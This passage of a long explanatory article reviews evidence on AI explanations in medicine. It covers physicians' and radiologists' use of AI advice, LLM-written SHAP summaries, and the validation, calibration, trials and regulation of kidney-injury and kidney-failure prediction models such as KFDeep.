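Orson Xu and colleagues repeated the dermatology experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming the skin disease themselves. AI advice raised the share of correct first answers by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice made little difference. Xu, the lead author, concludes in the MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that an explanation that helps an expert can mislead a beginner.

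The evidence that expertise protects doctors from wrong AI advice is weaker than it looks. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. The people judging moles started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

Because the task was harder, the researchers also gave it to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. But someone who did not know the diseases would fit this definition even if the AI had not influenced them, so the students' results may partly reflect their weaker knowledge of dermatology. A better test would show doctors wrong predictions for cases that most doctors get right on their own.

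The language model's text raised physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, the smallest gain of any addition. The prediction alone raised it by 25.8 points, though the difference was not statistically significant. The text did bring physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy, which is a benefit if it makes them ask for a second opinion when they should.

The order of events may also affect how much physicians defer to the AI. The share who were deferential rose by 19 points when they saw the AI's prediction and the text before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues recommend that physicians commit to a diagnosis first, although the order did not significantly affect final accuracy.

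### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better results for explanations. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 real cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

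Part of the advantage came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. Among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all formats, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI made a larger difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured the step-by-step format.

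Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to accept the advice. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this:

| Format | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
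| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw five possibilities, but just as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong than when it was right, which is hard to explain if they were checking it. These percentages come from different groups of cases, some of them small, so slight differences mean little.

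The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed. A satisfaction survey would have missed the difference.

Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. This conflicts with the advice to let doctors decide first. Both could be right, because a doctor who has already decided is probably harder to mislead and also harder to correct. The best order would then depend on how often the model is right and how serious its mistakes are.

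### Turning SHAP values into prose

A developer could have a language model turn a patient's SHAP values into a paragraph for a busy doctor. Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested a general version of this idea with 128 people. Participants saw charts from five explanation methods, with and without accompanying text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. These are participants' own ratings, so they could have felt that they understood a chart better while misreading it.

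A language model's written explanation can be wrong even if every SHAP value is correct. If a patient's uACR was never measured and the default of 11.9 mg/g has a negative SHAP value, the language model might write, "The normal albumin result is reassuring and suggests that the kidneys' filters are intact." The direction of the effect is right, and a normal result would support that interpretation, but this patient has no albumin result. The SHAP chart shows the number itself, which a doctor might question.

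Explanations written in fluent medical prose also tend to add mechanisms. A SHAP value of +0.14 for eGFR becomes "declining filtration is driving this patient's risk", a causal claim the value does not support. Language models newer than GPT-4 should make fewer mistakes when copying numbers and stating whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, but if they also know more medicine, they may be better at giving plausible medical reasons for wrong predictions.

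Developers can check some of this before any doctor sees the text. A program could compare each input, number and direction in the paragraph with the table of SHAP values, and flag every value the software filled in. Developers could also shuffle the SHAP values among the inputs, have the language model write a second paragraph from them, and ask nephrologists which one describes the real model. If they couldn't tell, the prose would not help them judge whether the attributions were right.

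## Evidence and rules for clinical use

A hospital could check every SHAP value and every sentence written from it, and still not know whether the model works on its own patients. Other kinds of evidence can answer that, and each detects a different failure:

| Evidence | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|
| Leakage audit | The model uses information that will be missing or meaningless in real use |
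| External validation | It ranks patients well only at the hospital that supplied its training data |
| Calibration check | Its predicted risks are too high or too low |
| Subgroup results | It works badly for some patients, such as women |
| Silent running | The live software receives late or missing data, or raises too many alarms |
| Trial of patient outcomes | The predictions are accurate, but acting on them does not help |
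| Monitoring | The model gets worse after launch |

Few AKI models have much of this evidence. Shi and colleagues rated 44 of the 47 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias, and only two followed patients forward in time instead of using old records.

### Leakage and the choice of patients

A leakage audit should check how the researchers chose their patients, as well as when each input would become available in real use. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained three deep networks on records from a Korean hospital, then tested them at a second Korean hospital and on American intensive-care data. Every patient needed at least 12 hours of data, but patients with acute kidney injury (AKI) needed at least 72 hours of data before the injury began. In the American data, three-quarters of all patients stayed for two and a half days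 or less. A network that could detect the length of a record might therefore have identified many AKI patients without using any kidney measurements. Training a model on record length alone would show how serious this problem is.

The networks had an AUROC of about 0.96 on the American data when the patient records included data up to the onset of AKI. The AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.71 when they predicted AKI 72 hours ahead.

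For KFDeep, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Kidney Failure Prediction Model*, removed the last three months of records before dialysis or a transplant so that preparations for treatment could not reveal the outcome. They also used only outpatient results and did not count dialysis for AKI as kidney failure. These safeguards are sensible, but some doubt remains because the point where a patient's record ends still depends on the outcome, as it did for CT-Former.

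### Other hospitals

DeepAKI, a deep network for intensive care, shows that a model with a sensible explanation can still perform worse at other hospitals. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Development and validation of a deep interpretable network*. They trained it on records from a Boston hospital to predict, every six hours, whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury (AKI) in the next 24 hours. Using integrated gradients to explain the predictions, they reported that the important inputs were clinically relevant. The AUROC was 0.799 on held-out patients from Boston, 0.763 at a group of other American hospitals and 0.676 at a hospital in Nanjing.

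The Nanjing patients had a median stay in intensive care of 7.1 days, compared with 2.3 in Boston, and 49% of them developed AKI, compared with 37% in Boston. Of the network's 152 inputs, 34 recorded only whether a measurement was present, so they depended on local testing habits. An explanation can correctly list the inputs the network uses without showing that they predict AKI less well elsewhere.

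In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied six American health systems and concluded that a model is likely to perform worse when it is moved from one site to another. They traced the drop to differences in risk factors between the populations.

Some other models have kept more of their performance in new settings. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a 2026 review, describes a test on 16,760 patients in 145 intensive-care units in the United States, the Netherlands and Italy, with an AUROC of 0.884 for moderate or severe AKI. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, found similar performance across six hospitals in three health systems. These AUROCs aren't comparable with DeepAKI's because the patients and outcomes differ, but the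 results show that performance doesn't have to fall sharply in a new setting.

### The veterans' model and women

In 2019 Google DeepMind published a deep network that predicts acute kidney injury (AKI) up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind trained it on the records of more than 700,000 US veterans, about 94% of them men. Jie Cao and colleagues (2022) studied how such a model would perform elsewhere. According to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, they rebuilt parts of it using decision trees and tested the result on 278,813 veterans' hospital stays and 165,359 stays at the university's own hospital. The rebuilt model performed worse for women than for men in both settings.

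Cao's team then added 10 trees trained on Michigan patients to the original 160. The extended model performed better overall at Michigan and narrowed the performance gap between men and women there, but the gap widened among the veterans. The team also matched Michigan women to women among the veterans. Performance still differed between the two groups, so patient characteristics could not explain all of the difference. The team suspects that the veterans' hospitals care for men and women differently.

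A hospital has to repeat the subgroup tests with its own patients after every model update. A global feature importance chart is a poor substitute because it averages over all patients. If 94% of them are men, women have only 6% of the weight in each average.

### Calibration

KFDeep's expected calibration error was 0.007 on held-back patients from Yinzhou, the Chinese district whose records trained it. This measure is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients with similar predictions. In the three external cohorts, it was between 0.056 and 0.079. The cohort with the highest AUROC, 0.936, had an average gap of 5.6 percentage points, although only 4.4% of its patients had kidney failure within the year. At least some of those predictions must have been too high, because if all of them had been too low, the average gap could not have exceeded 4.4 points.

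Ma and colleagues describe the calibration as generally reasonable and advise considering recalibration before using KFDeep in very different settings. The simplest way to recalibrate is to add a constant to the log-odds of every prediction. A constant of −0.75, for instance, turns a 10% risk into a 5% risk. This changes neither the AUROC nor the SHAP values on the log-odds scale, since the constant moves the patient's prediction and the average prediction equally. A well-calibrated model and one that roughly doubles every low risk can therefore have identical SHAP charts.

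### A displayed risk of 0.9

KFDeep's public calculator has a different problem. After the network has computed its prediction, the published code converts it into another number and prints that number as "The risk". An appendix explains that 0.6 means a higher risk than 60% of the population, so the calculator shows a rank and not a probability. The conversion is

$$\text{number shown}=0.1\,i+0.1\times\frac{p-c_i}{c_{i+1}}$$

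where $p$ is the raw prediction, $c_i$ and $c_{i+1}$ are the cut-offs on either side of it, and $i$ runs from 0 to 9. The highest cut-off below 1 is 0.034. The formula gives these results:

| Raw one-year risk | Number shown |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.52 |
| 3.4% | 0.84 |
| 3.5% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.98 |

A doctor who read a displayed value of 0.90 as a 90% chance of kidney failure could start preparing a patient for dialysis when her chance of needing it within a year is about 1 in 29. A patient with a 50% chance would have almost the same displayed value. The value isn't quite a rank either. The formula divides by the upper cut-off instead of the distance between the two cut-offs, so the display jumps from 0.84 to 0.90 when the raw risk barely changes.

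The good calibration reported for the Yinzhou patients must refer to the raw predictions, not the displayed values, which are spread from 0 to 1. Only about 6% of these patients had the outcome, so values spread that widely would have a Brier score above 0.2, but the reported score is 0.032.

SHAP applied to the raw output explains only the calculation before the conversion, so it can't show that the conversion exists. For the patient with a raw risk of 3.5%, it could even suggest low risk when the displayed risk is high. A few patients at very high risk raise the average prediction in Yinzhou to about 6%. If the cut-offs come from the same patients, her raw risk is higher than that of 90% of them but still below the average. Her SHAP values would add up to about −2.5 percentage points, so a waterfall plot would show a below-average risk next to a displayed risk of 0.90. A bar chart of global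 importance would not show this mismatch.

Running SHAP on the displayed number would give a total of roughly +0.4, which would match the screen better and make the mistake harder to notice. A calibration plot of the displayed numbers would clearly show the mistake, because only about 1% of the patients with a displayed risk of 0.5 would have kidney failure within the year.

### Silent running and KFDeep's pilot

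In a silent run, the software makes live predictions that the staff treating the patients can't see. The hospital later compares these predictions with what happened. This tests the whole system, including the data feed and the code, without letting the predictions influence the outcomes.

KFDeep shows why the code should be tested separately. At each visit, the network scales part of its memory according to the time since the last visit. The paper's equation divides that part by the gap in months plus 0.00001, while the published code adds 0.1. The difference hardly matters for a gap of three months, but at the first visit the gap is 0, so the equation multiplies by 100,000 and the code by 10. A hospital that programmed the model from the equation could get predictions that nobody has validated.

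Silent running also measures how many alarms staff would get. Lee and colleagues simulated this with old records, making a new prediction every 12 hours. The network with the highest AUROC in the ordinary test (0.961) raised an alarm for more than 98% of patients without AKI when the threshold was 0.5. Another network, with an AUROC of 0.924, raised an alarm for fewer than 8% of these patients and still detected between 72% and nearly 100% of AKI cases, depending on the hospital. A higher threshold might have reduced the first network's false alarms, but its AUROC did not reveal the problem.

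KFDeep's pilot covers two tertiary hospitals and 15 community health centres in Yinzhou. Ma and colleagues call it informational and write that it does not change clinical decisions. But staff see a colour-coded label of low, medium or high risk, which the developers say supports rapid triage, and can schedule follow-up visits in the same system. Some doctors will presumably see patients labelled high-risk sooner. This may be good, but it means the pilot is not a silent run. If the extra attention prevents kidney failure, correct predictions will later look like false alarms. The pilot isn't a trial either, since Ma and colleagues report no comparison group or patient outcomes. They propose large randomised trials as future work.

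### Trials of alerts

Even an alert that only passes on information can do harm. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a pop-up message telling staff that a patient's creatinine already met the definition of acute kidney injury. Ethics boards classed the study as minimal risk and did not require patients' consent. Among 6,030 patients randomly assigned at six American hospitals, the alerts made no overall difference. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

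The researchers separated teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing that results differed between sites, and the two non-teaching hospitals had only 765 patients, so chance may explain part of the difference. Patients with an alert were slightly more likely to get intravenous fluids, but the changes in care the researchers measured did not seem to explain the deaths.

Later trials added advice to the alert. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a bundle of recommended care in 2,208 patients in Nanjing. Doctors diagnosed and treated AKI more often, but outcomes did not improve. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (KAT-AKI, 2024), a team of specialists sent advice on each patient through the electronic record, also without benefit. *Electronic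 Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a meta-analysis, found no clear effect of alerts on deaths, but possibly less worsening of AKI and more dialysis.

All these alerts went off after AKI had begun. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used ESTOP-AKI, a machine learning model made of boosted trees, to find at-risk patients before AKI began. Half of the patients whose scores passed a low threshold got a visit from a nephrologist within six hours, and the rest got usual care.

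Staff in the usual-care group never saw the score, so that group was in effect a small silent run. The score performed about as expected there, with 13% of patients developing moderate or severe AKI within a week, compared with the 12% predicted from earlier validation. The consultations showed no benefit, but the treating teams fully followed only 41% of the nephrologists' advice on drugs and fluids, and with 180 patients the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

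The BigpAK-2 trial, which Churpek and colleagues compare with their own, had a better result. It enrolled surgical patients selected using a urine marker of kidney damage, and half of them received a bundle of preventive care.

| Trial | Trigger | Patients | Outcome | With intervention | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Creatinine shows AKI | 6,030 | Worse AKI, dialysis or death | 21.3% | 20.9% |
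| KAT-AKI | Creatinine shows AKI | 4,003 | Worse AKI, dialysis or death | 19.8% | 18.4% |
| Churpek and colleagues | Machine learning score | 180 | Any AKI | 42% | 36% |
| BigpAK-2 | Urine marker | 1,180 | Moderate or severe AKI | 14.4% | 22.3% |

BigpAK-2 prevented about one case for every 13 patients treated, most likely because care changed. Staff completed the bundle for 47% of patients in the intervention group and 5% of the others. None of the four trials compared alerts with and without an explanation.

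UCSF's *Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) After Surgery* registers a three-arm trial of a machine learning score. One arm uses the score alone and another adds recommendations for care, so the trial should help separate the effect of the score from that of the recommendations.

### After launch

A model can get worse even if no one changes it. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) retested one across successive COVID-19 variants and concluded that it remained accurate. The AUROC was 0.74 in the Omicron period. The calibration error rose from 0.02 at the start to 0.12. The rise was not statistically significant, but the interval around 0.12 ran from 0.04 to 0.47, so the study had too little data to rule out serious drift.

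Laboratories can also cause drift. Ma and colleagues calculated eGFR for KFDeep with the 2009 CKD-EPI equation. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dl, this equation gives an eGFR of 50, while the 2021 version gives 53. If a laboratory switched equations, KFDeep would probably predict lower risks immediately, even though patients' kidneys had not improved. KDIGO's planned new definition of AKI could similarly change the outcome that hospitals use to evaluate AKI models.

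### Should hospitals insist on an explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021) that doctors should not rely on post-hoc explanations for decisions about individual patients. An explanation may be wrong about the model, and even a correct one leaves the doctor to guess what it means. A coloured patch on an X-ray, for example, shows which area influenced a network's prediction but not which feature of that area mattered. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, but accept explanations as a tool for developers examining a model as a whole.

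London makes a related case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it worked. On this view, a hospital should ask for proof that a model is accurate and reliable, and an explanation can't replace that proof. This is a strict test, since hardly any kidney models have been through the controlled trials that new drugs require. Accuracy on old records would not be enough, as the asthma rule showed.

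In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin objects to using a black box model and explaining it afterwards. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because otherwise it would be the same as the model and nobody would need the black box. For data with meaningful columns, such as laboratory results, she thinks a readable model can often be about as accurate. In kidney medicine, for example, *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* describes a transparent warning score with an AUROC of 0.88 in development, 0.84 during the pandemic and 0.82 at seven other hospitals.

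SHAP's defenders can point to errors it has helped to find. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately swapped the codes of two operating rooms partway through the data for a model that predicts how long operations take. The swap hardly changed the model's overall error, but it was visible in a SHAP plot of how much one of the rooms contributed to that error over time. The same kind of plot might reveal a laboratory's change of eGFR equation.

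Much of this disagreement depends on who is using the explanation. A developer who sees a strange attribution has days to test it by changing inputs, retraining the model or checking the records, so SHAP's defenders are right about debugging. A doctor on a ward round can't do any of that, so Ghassemi and colleagues seem right about individual patients. Rudin's claim has to be tested separately for each model.

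### The readable alternative to KFDeep

For kidney failure, the obvious readable model is the Kidney Failure Risk Equation. In its four-variable form for patients outside North America, the five-year risk is

$$1-0.9365^{\exp(L)}$$

with

$$L=-0.2201\left(\tfrac{\text{age}}{10}-7.036\right)+0.2467\,(\text{male}-0.5642)-0.5567\left(\tfrac{\text{eGFR}}{5}-7.222\right)+0.4510\,(\ln\text{uACR}-5.137)$$

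where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women. A 60-year-old man with an eGFR of 40 and a uACR of 300 mg/g has a five-year risk of 7.4%, which is above the Austrian threshold of 5% for seeing a specialist. If nobody measured his uACR and the software inserted 11.9, his risk would come out at 1.8%, and he would not be referred.

Anyone can work this out with a calculator, without background data or a choice between versions of SHAP. But a readable equation does not prevent the mistake. It gives the same low risk whether 11.9 is a measurement or a default value, so someone still has to check where the number came from.

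Ma and colleagues compared KFDeep with the eight-variable equation and with a Cox model, which is also a weighted sum of the inputs and uses each patient's latest measurements. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Yinzhou | Beijing hospital | National cohort (C-STRIDE) | Registry (iCaReMe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk equation, 2 years | 0.863 | 0.732 | 0.789 | – |
| Cox model, 1 year | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.802 | 0.903 |
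| KFDeep, 1 year | 0.931 | 0.814 | 0.843 | 0.936 |

The Cox model is the fairer comparison because it predicts over the same year as KFDeep. KFDeep's advantage over it is between 0.03 and 0.07, which would be useful if it is confirmed. The advantage seems to depend on having a patient's past measurements. In British data with only one set of measurements per person, KFDeep had an AUROC of 0.883 and the four-variable equation had 0.882, although only 24 people in that test had kidney failure within a year.

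Whether a higher AUROC improves decisions depends on the threshold at which doctors act. Researchers can estimate this with the net benefit:

$$\frac{\text{correct referrals}}{n}-\frac{\text{unnecessary referrals}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $t$ is the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, 19 unnecessary referrals cancel out one correct one. Ma and colleagues plotted KFDeep's net benefit against referring everyone and referring no one. A clinic that already uses the risk equation would learn more from a comparison between KFDeep and that equation.

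There is a reasonable case for using KFDeep in clinics that have years of results for each patient, once they have corrected the display and checked the model's calibration locally. There is little reason to prefer it to the equation for a patient with only one set of results.

### Reporting standards and the law

None of the main standards or rules requires SHAP. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for reporting prediction models, has 27 main items, none about explanation methods. Under the checklist, researchers should specify what the model outputs, such as a probability or a class, and how users should handle missing inputs. Following those two items closely would have drawn attention to KFDeep's rank and its default uACR.

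PROBAST+AI (2025), a tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of prediction model studies, covers participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis, but has no separate section for explanations. The original 2019 version includes a question about whether the predictors were excluded from the outcome's definition. For a creatinine-based AKI model, that question is more useful than whether the model comes with a SHAP chart.

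In the United States, some software that advises doctors falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the guidance, the basis includes more than a list of attributions. It also includes a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results. The software should also tell the doctor when a patient's data are missing or unusual. Urgent alarms are harder to exempt because doctors may not have time to review the basis for them.

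FDA staff have also proposed a way to test explanations, though it is research and not official guidance. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose scoring explanations for consistency, plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and usefulness to the person doing the task. They tried the first three on artificial mammograms. Heat maps changed noticeably when they lowered the X-ray dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. A kidney model's developers could run a similar test by changing creatinine values within the laboratory's measurement error and checking whether the SHAP ranking changes.

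Under the European Union's AI Act, most medical-device AI that needs outside certification is high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe any functions that help explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system. Displaying a risk of 0.90 when the actual risk is 3.5% would be hard to reconcile with Article 13, even with a SHAP chart.

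These duties were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed a new date of 2 August 2028. A separate proposal from December 2025 would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices and regulate them mainly through the medical device rules.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. It covers a list of uses that includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general, so a clinic patient with a KFDeep score would usually have no such right under the Act. Where the right applies, the explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could meet this requirement by explaining that the score led to an earlier appointment and that the doctor also considered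 a falling eGFR, without publishing any attributions.
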